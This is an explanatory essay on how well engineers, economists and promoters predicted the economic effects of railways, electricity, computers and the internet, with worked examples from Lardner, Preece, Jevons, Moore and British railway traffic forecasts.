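# How well experts predicted the economic effects of railways, electricity, computers and the internet

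## General-purpose technologies and what it means to predict their effects

Railways, electricity, computers and the internet each spread through most of the economy and changed what firms made, how they organised work and where people lived. As they spread, engineers, economists, investors, officials and writers published predictions of what would follow. Judging these predictions requires a reasonably firm account of what the technologies did and a way to tell which part of a prediction was right.

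Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent new products or processes. The definition goes back to a paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg that first circulated in 1992, and *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates it as these three criteria. Most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so the label marks a difference of degree. Even clear cases such as electricity and information technology differ. Electricity reached American industries more evenly, but its price relative to other consumer prices fell about tenfold over the twentieth century, while the relative price of computers fell about 10,000-fold in the forty years after 1960.

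Scholars disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use six characteristics instead of three, including a crude beginning and the absence of close substitutes. They offer a narrow definition, under which the technology must have many uses, and a wide one, under which most of the economy must use it, even if only for one purpose. Railways have the single purpose of moving goods and people, so they qualify only under the wide definition, which these economists prefer. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is worth having. He argues that the cotton gin had enormous consequences despite its single purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has had hardly any despite its many purposes. Bekar and his co-authors answer that the pen does not meet their criteria because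 it has plenty of substitutes, and that the theory allows for single-purpose inventions that matter a great deal.

The dispute over the definition matters for forecasting because some economists require a general-purpose technology to affect the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues leave this requirement out, because otherwise nobody could ask whether such technologies always disrupt the economy or raise growth. They give the example of the laser, which astronomers, hospitals and shops all use, but which fitted into existing ways of working with little disruption. On their view, calling a technology general-purpose does not predict anything about growth, so the IMF's (2025) judgement that AI is likely to be general-purpose is not in itself a growth forecast.

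### From first use to measurable effect

The table gives the main dates. The railway dates come from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, and most of the electricity and computer dates come from Jovanovic and Rousseau. "Points" are percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker.

| Technology | First commercial use | Wide adoption | Measurable economic effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
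| Railways (Britain) | 1830, Liverpool and Manchester line | Early 1850s, with the trunk routes in place and about 7,000 miles open | 0.16 points in 1830–50, rising to 0.26 in 1850–70 |
| Electricity (US) | 1882, Pearl Street power station in New York | 1920s; nearly 70% of households had a connection by 1929 | Productivity growth picks up after 1915 |
| Computers (US) | Early 1950s | From the 1970s in the leading industries, after 1985 in the slowest | Substantial from the mid-1970s, largest in 1995–2004 |
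| Internet (US) | About 1990, when companies began to sell access | About 2000, with roughly half of adults online | No separate estimate; part of the information technology figures |

The internet row has little in it because growth economists seldom separate the internet from the computers it connects. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the internet as a separate general-purpose technology, but Jovanovic and Rousseau treat it as one stage in the spread of information technology.

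The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first commercial use and its measurable effect on the whole economy. Crafts put it at about 80 years for steam, counting from James Watt's engine, and about 40 for electricity, counting from the first commercial generating stations. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) again found a substantial lag for both. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he attributed the lag to the time it takes for the technology itself to improve and for firms to make complementary investments, reorganise and learn. Railways affected growth sooner. Britain built them so fast that by 1855 their capital stock equalled 30 per cent of a year's GDP, and their largest contribution to growth came within forty years of the first major line.

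The length of these lags depends on the start date chosen. Jovanovic and Rousseau begin the electrical era in 1894, twelve years after the Pearl Street power station opened, because electricity then supplied about one per cent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. By the same one-per-cent rule, they begin the computer era in 1971, some two decades after the first commercial machines. Bekar and colleagues regard any such date as partly arbitrary, since a general-purpose technology is a body of knowledge that accumulates over decades. Unlike a forecast that names a calendar year, a rule of thumb such as "forty years from invention to effect" depends on this partly arbitrary choice of start date.

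### How economists measure the effect

The usual yardstick is total factor productivity, the output growth left over after one has counted the growth of labour and capital. The method that does the counting is growth accounting. It starts from an assumed relation between inputs and output,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. A is total factor productivity. In growth rates this becomes

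growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

so output per worker rises either because workers have more equipment or because the same workers and equipment produce more. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure everything else and subtract.

For example, British output grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, while capital grew by 2.9 per cent, labour by 1.1 and land by 0.1, according to *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021), which counts land as a third input. The income shares are 0.35 for capital, 0.50 for labour and 0.15 for land. Multiplying each input's growth by its share gives contributions of 1.02 percentage points from capital, 0.55 from labour and 0.02 from land. These add up to 1.59 of the 2.3 points of output growth, and the remaining 0.71 is total factor productivity growth.

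Since A is a remainder, any error in measuring output becomes an error in A. An estimate from 1981 put British total factor productivity growth for 1800–1830 at 1.45 per cent a year. The newest estimate is 0.37 per cent, mainly because historians have revised output growth downwards. A prediction made in 1800 of spectacular industrial progress would therefore have seemed much more accurate in 1981 than it does now. Total factor productivity is also not the same as technology. It rises when firms waste less, run their plant closer to capacity or gain from larger scale, and it misses technical progress built into new machines, which the method counts as capital.

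To isolate one technology's contribution to growth, economists therefore add the growth in the equipment that embodies it, weighted by the share of national income which that equipment earns, to the productivity growth of the sector that produces it, weighted by that sector's size. The result is small at first because the new equipment earns only a small share of income, as in Crafts's figures for railways. Between 1830 and 1850 railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year, but railway profits were only 0.6 per cent of GDP, so the contribution was 0.14 percentage points. Over the next twenty years growth fell to 5.9 per cent while the profit share rose to 2.1 per cent, and the contribution was 0.12 points. The railways' own productivity growth in those same years, 3.5 per cent a year in a sector equal to 4 per cent of GDP, added another 0.14.

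Crafts used this method to compare steam, electricity and information technology. These figures are from his later version with Woltjer, in percentage points a year. Steam includes the railways.

| Technology and period | From more equipment | From total factor productivity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1830 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1870 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
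| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1919 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, US, 1919–1929 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Electricity, US, 1929–1941 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Information technology, US, 1974–1995 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Information technology, US, 1995–2004 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Information technology, US, 2004–2012 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The 1920s figure for electricity includes the estimated gains other industries made by redesigning their factories around electric motors. Without them, the figure is 0.14. Steam contributed almost nothing to growth in the decades people most associate with it. Information technology contributed about four times as much in its best years as electricity did in its best decade.

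Steam ranks well behind information technology in every version of the estimates, but electricity's place is less certain. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimated its contribution at 0.98 points a year for 1919–1929, more than double the later figure, but aimed for upper bounds where the data were poor. Statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality in a way they cannot for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.1 points to each of the two columns for information technology. All the figures are gross. They measure what investment in the technology yielded without subtracting what the same money would have earned elsewhere, so they do not show how much slower growth would have been without the technology.

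The comparison still shows roughly how large and how fast the effects were. Forecasters were wrong if they expected any of these technologies to add several percentage points a year to growth, or expected steam or electricity to measurably raise national productivity within a decade. Crafts argued that the best-known puzzle in this field, the apparent absence of computers from the productivity statistics of the 1980s, arose largely because economists had expected too much too soon.

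### The separate judgements inside a forecast

In 1882, when the lights came on around Pearl Street, anyone predicting what electricity would do to the American economy had to judge how good and how cheap it would get, who would buy it and for what, and how quickly firms would reorganise. Most households had little reason to pay for a connection until after 1915, when inventors began to supply appliances to plug in. Many textile mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts, and the larger gains came only with new layouts.

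The forecaster can get to productivity only after these three, and productivity does not determine what happens to jobs or places. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite the argument that electric appliances drew more women into paid employment by cutting the hours that housework took. Bekar and colleagues trace a line from electrically driven machine tools to Ford's assembly line, then to the mass-produced family car, and then to the suburb. Structural change means lasting changes of this sort in what an economy produces, where, with which occupations and in what kinds of firm. These changes can be large even when the effect on total output is modest, as it was for electricity.

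Predicting the effects of a general-purpose technology involves six judgements, about performance and cost, use and demand, speed of reorganisation, productivity, jobs, and the location and structure of industry. Being right about one is weak evidence of being right about the next. For example, an engineer who knew in 1830 that high-pressure boilers could save coal had no special knowledge of where mill owners would build their mills.

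The people who made such forecasts also differed in what they knew. Some were experts in the technology, some in the industry that used it, and some in the economy as a whole. Engineers and inventors knew the machines, and economists studied output, wages and prices. Operators and investors saw orders and costs, and they had money at stake, which gave them a reason to find out the truth and sometimes a reason to exaggerate. Officials had statistics and had to plan or regulate. Outsiders, such as novelists, journalists and political writers, had no professional standing in the technology or in economics.

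### What makes an old forecast checkable

A forecast can be scored if it names an event that an observer could recognise, a date by which it should happen, and a baseline. The baseline is the level from which change is measured, together with what a simple method, such as continuing the recent trend, would have predicted. "Railways will transform the nation" has none of these. IBM's sales forecast for its 650 computer in the 1950s at least included a number. According to the Computer History Museum, the company predicted that it would sell 50, and it made nearly 2,000. IBM had designed the machine and set its price, but still underestimated demand by a factor of about forty.

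A much better-known forecast is attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM, who supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." There is no good evidence that he did. Kevin Maney, who wrote a biography of Watson, could find no speech, document or article from the time that contains the remark, and the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson calls it "probably apocryphal". Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, passes on an explanation from IBM. In April 1953 Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told stockholders that the company had taken the plans for one machine, the 701, to about 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. The earliest printing of the quotation that Shapiro could find was in a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, though the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had printed a version in 1965. Retellings differ on the year and on which Watson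 said it.

Even if the remark were genuine, it would be a poor test, because it has no date attached and would have been roughly correct about the following ten years.

Informed people did say things similar to the invented quotation. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it very possible that a single machine could handle every problem the country might bring to it. Around 1951 the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree said that the three computers then under construction in Britain would be enough, according to a colleague's recollection published in 1970. Hartree knew as much about calculating machines as anyone in the country, but his expertise was in scientific computation, and he was answering a question about everybody else's demand for it. Unlike the invented quotation, his reported remark is useful evidence of how technical experts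 judge demand outside their own field.

Lists of famous mistakes are full of invented quotations. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) describes an article in which Maney checked about half a dozen well-known sayings attributed to technology leaders and found only one of them legitimate. Even a list of genuine quotations would mislead, because people remember and reprint forecasts that were strikingly wrong or strikingly right and forget the ordinary ones. This survivorship bias also affects the stories about the 650 and Hartree, which survive partly because the outcome made them funny. We can't work out engineers' hit rate, the share of their checkable forecasts that came true in time, from ten bad predictions without knowing how many they made altogether. To measure it, someone has to choose a set of predictions before looking at the outcomes, such as every prediction in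 one report or one run of a magazine, and score them all.

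## Predictions of how good and how cheap the technology would become

Hartree misjudged how many computers other people would want, a question outside his field. Technical experts have made both very good and very bad predictions about how fast, powerful or cheap a technology would become, which seems to be within their expertise. Four famous examples are forecasts about steamships, electric lamps, coal and computer chips.

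### Steam across the Atlantic

Ships with steam engines had crossed the ocean before 1835, but they relied heavily on their sails. The *Savannah* used steam for only 80 hours of a 29-day passage in 1819 (Farr, 1963, *The Steamship Great Western*). When promoters in Bristol, London and Liverpool began planning regular steam services to New York, Dionysius Lardner, a clergyman and famous populariser of science, worked out how far a ship could go on the coal it could carry.

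Lardner (1835), in *Steam Navigation*, began with speed. In the four years to June 1834, Admiralty steamers had made 51 voyages between Falmouth and Corfu at an average of 7¼ miles an hour. For fuel he took the 15 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour that factory boilers burned in the north of England, and cut it by a third because experiments had shown marine boilers to be more economical. He thought a ship built for long voyages could carry 1½ tons of coal per horsepower, and he kept a quarter of a ton of that for emergencies. This gives

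range = speed × usable coal per horsepower ÷ coal burned per horsepower per hour

= 7¼ × 2,800 lb ÷ 10 lb ≈ 2,000 miles

The west coast of Ireland is about 1,900 miles from Newfoundland, and New York is another 1,200 miles farther, so Lardner described routes with a coaling stop in Newfoundland or the Azores. He called his figure the "probable present limit", and at the start of the same chapter he wrote that he expected improvements would soon let steam connect the most distant points of the earth.

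Lardner was apparently less careful when speaking in public. Farr reports that in Liverpool in December 1835 Lardner called a direct voyage from New York "perfectly chimerical" and compared it to a voyage to the Moon. At Bristol the following August he only urged caution and put the longest possible run at 2,080 miles. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who was designing the *Great Western* for the Bristol company, was in the audience. He pointed out errors in the calculation and said that a ship built on the latest principles could easily make nine or ten miles an hour.

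The *Great Western* sailed in April 1838 and reached New York in 15 days and 5 hours, averaging 8.75 knots (about ten miles an hour). Lardner had expected the ship to need 1,348 tons of coal, but it burned 457 of the 600 tons on board.

The ship carried about 1.3 tons of coal per horsepower, close to what he had allowed. But he overestimated how much coal it would burn and underestimated its speed. It burned about 6.2 pounds per horsepower per hour instead of 10, and (taking his miles as land miles) it went nearly 40 per cent faster than the Admiralty packets. Because the two errors compounded, his limit was far too low. At that speed and rate of coal use, the ship's 600 tons would have taken it more than 4,800 miles, well over twice his limit.

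The University of Houston's account of the dispute emphasizes size instead. A ship's room for coal grows with the cube of its length, but its coal consumption grows only with the square, so a big enough ship can cross any ocean. This argument is right in principle, but Lardner had already allowed for roughly as much coal per horsepower as the *Great Western* carried. The ship did better than he predicted mostly because of its fuel economy and speed.

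Lardner had better figures available. Joshua Field, a partner in Maudslay and Field, which later built the *Great Western*'s engines, had told a parliamentary committee that marine engines burned 8 pounds of coal an hour. That figure would have raised the limit to 2,500 miles, but Lardner preferred his own observations. He also reported that Welsh coal would cut consumption by about a third, which would have raised the limit to 3,000 miles.

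Odlyzko (2016), in *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, blames the mistake on dated statistics and on a belief, common at the time, that progress came in jumps. His *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* finds the same belief in early Victorian thinking about transport. People expected a great invention to spread quickly, use up its potential and then stop improving. An engineer who thought this way had no reason to distrust a four-year-old average, and Lardner went on applying his old data to the best engines of 1838.

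In a later edition of his book, *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, Lardner dropped the mileage limit and called the longest ocean voyages "a question not of practicability, but merely of profit". Making a profit was difficult. According to Farr, the *Liverpool*, a rival steamer, turned back for more coal six days into its first crossing, and its owners went into liquidation in 1840. Samuel Cunard built a lasting service with four ships and a £60,000 government mail contract.

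Most retellings get the forecast wrong. The Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* says he declared the crossing impossible because of water resistance, but his calculation was about coal. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* went to the other extreme and denied that he had ever called the crossing impracticable. The Spectator reported in December 1853 that Lardner had just made the same denial in a letter to *The Times*, and that a reader had replied by citing the sixth edition of Lardner's book, which accepts an unbroken run of 2,500 miles and rejects one of 3,500.

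By then people were using the story of Lardner's blunder to discredit other scientists. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* quotes a Louisville newspaper that cited it as a reason to ignore scientists who doubted John Ericsson's new ship, which ran on hot air instead of steam. Those doubts were justified, and the ship's owners soon replaced its engines with steam engines.

### Dividing the electric light

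By 1878 arc lamps, in which current jumps between two carbon rods, had lit York railway station and a few football matches, according to Grace's Guide. They were much too bright for a sitting room. To compete with gas, engineers had to divide the current among many small lamps, which they called subdividing the light. In 1879, according to Hansard, public bodies put 35 bills before Parliament for powers to use electric light. A select committee under the chemist Lyon Playfair considered whether local authorities and gas companies should have such powers.

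Historians usually cite William Preece, the Post Office's electrician, as the leading sceptic. In a lecture that February, before the committee met, he argued that with a fixed electromotive force, light falls with the square of the number of lamps if they are in series (one after another on the same wire) and with the cube if they are in parallel (each on its own branch). He therefore called subdivision an "ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp.

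Each lamp's light does fall steeply as lamps are added to the equipment Preece had in mind. If the generator and the main wires have much more resistance than the lamps, adding lamps in parallel hardly changes the total current, so each of n lamps gets about 1/n of it. Heat is proportional to the square of the current, so each lamp gives off about 1/n² of the heat that a single lamp would. Its light falls even faster, because a cooler carbon gives off a smaller share of its energy as light.

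But if the lamps have high resistance and the generator has very little, each lamp receives nearly the full voltage V however many others are burning, and its heat is V²/R, where R is the lamp's own resistance. High-resistance lamps also draw less current for the same power, so they need much less copper in the mains. Thomas Edison designed his system on these principles in 1879. Preece had treated both resistances as fixed, but an inventor could change them.

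William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, was more hopeful. He told the committee that copper conductors could carry power from Niagara Falls over hundreds of miles. His forecast was about transmission and did not directly answer Preece's argument about small lamps, but it relied on the same solution, since a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and less wasted energy.

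Experts were slow to accept that Edison had succeeded with his electric lamp. According to The Engineer's *January 1880*, the magazine openly disbelieved the first newspaper reports of it. Late in 1880, in a lecture printed in Chemical News, a rival inventor still considered it uncertain whether anyone could divide, distribute and measure electric light like gas, and at what cost. The Pearl Street station showed in 1882 that it was technically possible.

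The problem of cost took longer to solve. According to *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, written later in the decade, engineers had mastered distribution from a central station, but investors had put £500,000 into the business and the surviving companies were probably worth less than a tenth of that. Investors who bought shares because they saw that Preece was wrong about the physics would still have lost money.

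### Jevons and Babbage on coal

The economist William Stanley Jevons asked in *The Coal Question* (1865) how long Britain could go on growing on coal. He took the 83.6 million tons that British mines produced in 1861 and a growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year, so that consumption t years later would be

83.6 × 1.035^t million tons

After a century this comes to about 2,600 million tons a year. The total for 1861 to 1970 is about 103,000 million tons, more than the 83,000 million that the geologist Edward Hull thought lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. The table compares the calculation with actual British coal output, because Jevons's "consumption" includes exports.

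| Year | Jevons's calculation (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | about 190 |

Jevons's calculation of British coal use was almost exact for ten years, but its figure for a hundred years ahead, 2,600 million tons a year, was nearly fourteen times too high. Output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913. Jevons used the figure to show that growth would have to slow, and never expected Britain to burn that much coal. He predicted that British progress would be noticeably checked "considerably within a century". He expected deeper mines to make coal more expensive and give countries with cheaper coal the advantage.

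Engerman (2005), in *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts*, finds Jevons's forecast hard to grade because it was close on the timing of Britain's relative decline but wrong about the reasons. His son, H. Stanley Jevons, repeated the analysis in 1915 and moved the predicted exhaustion of the mines to up to 200 years away, because prospectors had found more coal in the previous half-century than the country had used.

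About thirty years before *The Coal Question*, Charles Babbage, the designer of mechanical computers, accepted that the world's coal mines might eventually run out. He argued that rising costs would lead people to invent other sources of heat long before then, possibly by drawing power from the sea. Jevons devoted a chapter to possible substitutes, including wind, tides and petroleum, and dismissed them all. The main substitutes in twentieth-century Britain were oil and natural gas, so Babbage was right to expect substitutes, though not the one he suggested. His forecast was also much harder to prove wrong than Jevons's because he gave no date or quantity.

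### Moore's forecast for chips

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast in the magazine *Electronics* about the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on a chip spreads its fixed costs and so lowers the cost per component, but past a certain point the growing risk of a defect raises that cost again. Moore tracked how the number of components that gave the lowest cost per component changed from year to year. Because he used this number instead of the largest possible one, his forecast was about cost as well as performance.

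In 1965, the cost per component was lowest for chips with about 60 components, a number that had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Gordon Moore saw no reason why this growth should not continue for at least ten more years. Ten more doublings would multiply the number by 1,024, so he predicted about 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

The densest chips of 1975 had tens of thousands of components, so he was roughly right. That year he looked at where the gains had come from, concluded that one source was nearly used up, and predicted that doubling would soon take two years. The slower rate lasted for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020, an average of one doubling every 2.2 years. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that each doubling was taking the company about two and a half years. Clock speeds had risen along with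 the number of transistors, but they levelled off around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot.

### Extending a trend and asserting a limit

Moore extrapolated a measured rate of change for a stated number of years. Lardner and Preece each named a limit, so they had to be right about every design that anyone might try. Both did their arithmetic correctly but used values that engineers were already improving. In October 1838 correspondents of The Spectator were still arguing about whether a marine engine burned 0.6 or 0.75 tons of fuel a day for every ten horsepower. The higher figure came from the *Great Western* and included resin burned along with the coal. Lardner had assumed nearly a full ton, which was too high by either figure. A limit is much safer when it follows from a law of nature, like the maximum efficiency of a heat engine working between two given temperatures, which no inventor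 has exceeded.

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that a past rate will continue, so they don't need to know which invention will come next. Moore could be right about 1975 without knowing how engineers would achieve what he predicted. But extrapolation doesn't indicate when the trend will stop, and Jevons's table shows that a rate that fits for ten years can be badly wrong over a hundred.

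Moore's example also makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because people remember his forecast for having held. The cruising speed of airliners had roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and 1965. Someone who extended that trend in 1965 would have expected supersonic travel to be ordinary by the end of the century, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1965. Moore also had an advantage that most forecasters lack, because chip makers adopted his rate as a target and planned their research and factories around it, which helped make the forecast come true. Brunel also had some control over the outcome, since he was predicting the speed of a ship he was about to build.

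Survivorship bias affects all four of these famous cases, so they can't show how often extrapolation works or how often technical experts are right. A fairer test is a set of technical predictions published in 1967, which a researcher later scored. The predictions about computing did best.

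## Predictions of railway traffic and revenue in Britain, 1825 to 1850

British railway promoters needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, and members of Parliament wanted evidence that a line would be profitable before approving it. Promoters therefore had to predict demand as well as technical performance, because a railway that ran as its engineers had promised could still lose money if too few people used it. Historians can compare the many numerical forecasts of demand from the parliamentary hearings with the companies' accounts.

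The earliest promoters were wrong about what their railways would carry. Those behind the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in September 1830, expected its revenue to come from cotton, coal, cattle and iron. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, an early prospectus did not mention passengers as a source of revenue. In 1825 Sir John Barrow, a promoter of polar and African exploration, wrote in the *Quarterly Review* that people would as soon be fired off on a rocket as ride behind a steam engine at eighteen or twenty miles an hour, though they might trust it with their property. George Buchanan, a civil engineer, disagreed in March 1830. He had watched people travel on the Stockton and Darlington line in horse-drawn coaches that ran on the rails, and he knew the results of the previous year's locomotive trials.

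Buchanan was right. By 1838 passengers supplied about half of the Liverpool and Manchester's revenue, and in 1844 more than two-thirds of the whole industry's. Goods fell short of what the promoters had expected. Lardner later explained that the rival canal had cut its charges to the railway's level and ran up to the warehouses in Manchester and the docks in Liverpool, so merchants saved the cost of carting. Other companies revised their plans almost at once. In October 1830 the promoters of a line between Edinburgh and Glasgow expected £17,600 a year from passengers, and by December £48,000.

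### How the traffic takers worked

From 1832 promoters hired specialists called traffic takers to produce these figures. Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway, devised their method for that company's parliamentary hearings, and it soon became standard. Observers stood at chosen points along the road for two weeks, day and night, and counted the stage coaches. They allowed ten passengers for a coach with four horses and eight for one with two. They could check the totals against tax records, because the government licensed every coach for a stated route and number of seats, and coaches ran on average about 60 per cent full. The traffic taker then calculated

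passenger revenue = coach passengers × 2 × miles travelled × fare per mile

with a usual fare of two old pence a mile (there were 240 pence in a pound). For goods he counted only what already moved by road in the direction of the railway, priced it at the lower railway rates and assumed no increase. A third of the revenue went on working expenses, and the rest was profit.

The assumption that a railway would double the number of passengers rested on very little evidence. The treasurer of the Liverpool and Manchester testified that coaches had carried 450 people a day between the two towns and that his trains, after 21 months, carried up to 1,200. The London and Birmingham's secretary presumed that his line would attract at least twice the coach traffic. Parliament passed the bill, and later promoters cited it as a precedent. The allowance for working expenses had even weaker support. John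 Miller, the engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow, admitted that he found it hard to judge and justified a third mainly by pointing out that most other companies had used it.

The method still produced an accurate forecast of passenger revenue for Miller's line. In 1838 the line's promoters forecast 341,421 passengers a year travelling an average of 29 miles at two pence a mile, which comes to about £82,500. In the year to June 1845 passengers paid £82,300.

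All three numbers in that forecast were wrong. In the first half of 1843 the line carried 50 per cent more passengers than forecast, but their average journey, 23.3 miles, was a fifth shorter than forecast, and their average fare, 1.31 pence a mile, was about a third lower. The errors mostly cancelled, leaving revenue about a fifth below the forecast (1.50 × 0.80 × 0.655 = 0.79). Revenue reached the forecast after two more years of growth, which the method did not allow for.

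### How the forecasts of the 1830s scored

In 1975 the historian M. C. Reed compared the forecasts that six railway companies made in 1836 with their results in 1843. The six had about a sixth of the capital in British railways. Odlyzko added up their figures to get these totals, in thousands of pounds.

| | 1836 forecast | 1843 result | Result as share of forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction cost | 5,687 | 11,597 | 204% |
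| Passenger revenue | 613 | 554 | 90% |
| Goods revenue | 433 | 287 | 66% |
| Total revenue | 1,046 | 841 | 80% |
| Working expenses | 461 | 320 | 70% |
| Profit | 585 | 520 | 89% |

Individual lines earned between 60 and 106 per cent of their forecast revenue. The Birmingham and Gloucester, which fell furthest short, was meant to be part of a through route to Bristol, and its traffic rose by 67 per cent once the connecting line opened. Revenue per mile across the industry rose 13.5 per cent between 1843 and 1845, so Odlyzko concludes that by 1845 the original forecasts were accurate to within 5 or 10 per cent. He considers them more accurate than modern forecasts for large transport projects.

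By 1845 the London and South Western Railway was also earning about what its promoters had forecast. They had valued the existing passenger traffic between London and Southampton at £118,499 a year, doubled it, added goods and other income, and forecast £344,285. In 1837, when shareholders grew nervous, the directors asked William Chaplin, who ran coaches, for his own estimate of the passenger traffic. Using his figure raises the forecast to £354,935. The line took £350,000 in the year to June 1845, almost exactly midway between the two forecasts. The directors had added other sources of income to Chaplin's estimate and declared an "absolute certainty" of at least £402,654, which revenue had still not reached in 1846.

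This record is good, but measuring it in 1845 makes it look better than it was. Traffic takers expected traffic to jump to a new level within a year or so of a line's opening and then stay there. That was too optimistic at first, since the London and South Western took only £267,000 in the year to June 1841, and too pessimistic later, as traffic kept growing. They did not forecast for a particular year, and the actual figures happened to rise past their forecasts in the mid-1840s. Even so, they were forecasting for a kind of transport that hardly anyone had used when they started, and their error of a fifth was small compared with the engineers' errors.

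### Why the cost estimates were worse

The six lines cost twice what their engineers had estimated, and the Liverpool and Manchester cost two and a half times its first estimate of £510,000. These overruns hurt investors more than any mistake about traffic. Profit came within 11 per cent of the forecast, but it was spread over twice the capital, so the return was 4.5 per cent instead of the promised 10.3 per cent.

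Engineers knew that railways were costing more than estimated. In the early 1840s the engineer Charles Vignoles condemned the "reckless, ruinous, and unpardonable excess" of spending over estimates, though his own suspension bridge in Kiev later cost nearly twice his estimate. Costs overran in the 1830s partly because companies split the earthworks among small contractors, who bid at the estimated price and then did shoddy work, abandoned the job or went bankrupt.

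Many cost estimates were deliberately too low, because promoters routinely left out expenses that every insider knew to be unavoidable. Engineers had a reason to understate costs too, since a railway might not have been built if they had given its true cost. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) quotes the engineer Francis Whishaw, who had often heard it said that the country would have built less than a tenth of its railways if investors had seen real estimates.

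Traffic takers also worked for promoters and had reasons to exaggerate. The difference may be that their main figure was easy to check. Anyone could look up how many seats the coaches had, and rival companies hired their own traffic takers to attack the numbers in committee. There were no such records for goods, and stories circulated of sheep being driven back and forth past the observers to raise the count. The forecasts for goods were much less accurate than those for passengers.

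### The Railway Mania

By 1844 trade had recovered, a few lines were paying dividends of 10 per cent, and investors wanted more railways. In the boom that followed, which contemporaries called the Railway Mania, Parliament authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Britain had only about 2,000 miles open when the boom began. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, over 7 per cent of GDP.

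For the lines that Parliament approved in 1845, traffic takers forecast revenue of £4.67 million and profit of £2.85 million on £40.9 million of capital, a return of 7 per cent. Investors treated this as a minimum because almost everyone believed that traffic on the earlier railways had exceeded "the most sanguine expectations".

The belief was right about passenger numbers but wrong about revenue. Samuel Smiles, then secretary of a railway company and later famous for writing about self-help, reported that 13 lines had carried 230 per cent of the passengers forecast for them, but he did not give their revenue. A short calculation would have exposed the mistake. Everybody knew that the lines had cost about twice the estimates and that dividends averaged 5 or 6 per cent instead of the promised 10 to 15, so total profit, and therefore revenue, could only have been close to the forecasts.

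Lardner had helped spread the belief. In his rules for railway investors of December 1835, he told them to expect twice as many passengers as the coaches carried. In June 1836 he raised this to three times, and that August he told a scientific meeting in Bristol that the increase was fourfold. Railway directors were quoting the new figure within a week. George Porter, the head of statistics at the Board of Trade, repeated it in his standard reference work in 1838 and left it unchanged in the 1851 edition.

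As confidence rose, interest in careful forecasts faded. Prospectuses replaced tables of traffic with lists of distinguished committee members. In 1846 Parliament had more than twice as many railway bills to consider as the year before, and it stopped requiring evidence about traffic. By 1847 the traffic takers had lost their profession. That year Chaplin, whose own estimate ten years earlier had been almost perfect, told shareholders of the London and South Western, which he now chaired, that there was little need for traffic evidence.

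### Adding up the promises

Odlyzko argues that anyone could have seen that investors' hopes were impossible by adding them together. The revenue that an industry needs is

revenue = capital × rate of return ÷ (1 − working expenses as a share of revenue)

For capital he uses two figures. By August 1846 the lines already open, those under construction and those that Parliament had just approved came to £217 million, which he rounds down to £200 million. Many people also expected railways to replace most of the turnpikes, the main toll roads, within a few years. That meant about 20,000 miles, which at the promised £20,000 a mile would cost £400 million. With a return of 10 per cent and working expenses of a third of revenue,

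£200 million × 0.10 ÷ ⅔ = £30 million a year

£400 million × 0.10 ÷ ⅔ = £60 million a year

In 1845 the whole industry took about £6 million. Revenue would have had to grow between five and ten times by about 1850.

In 1850 Britain's railways earned £12.7 million in revenue on £246 million of capital. If working expenses were 42 per cent of revenue, as Lardner estimated for the mid-1840s, the return on that capital was about 3 per cent.

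Enthusiasts hoped for a return of 10 per cent, though not every investor did. The result does not depend on that figure. At the traffic takers' own return of 7 per cent and working expenses of 40 per cent of revenue, the £217 million already committed would still require revenue of £25 million a year.

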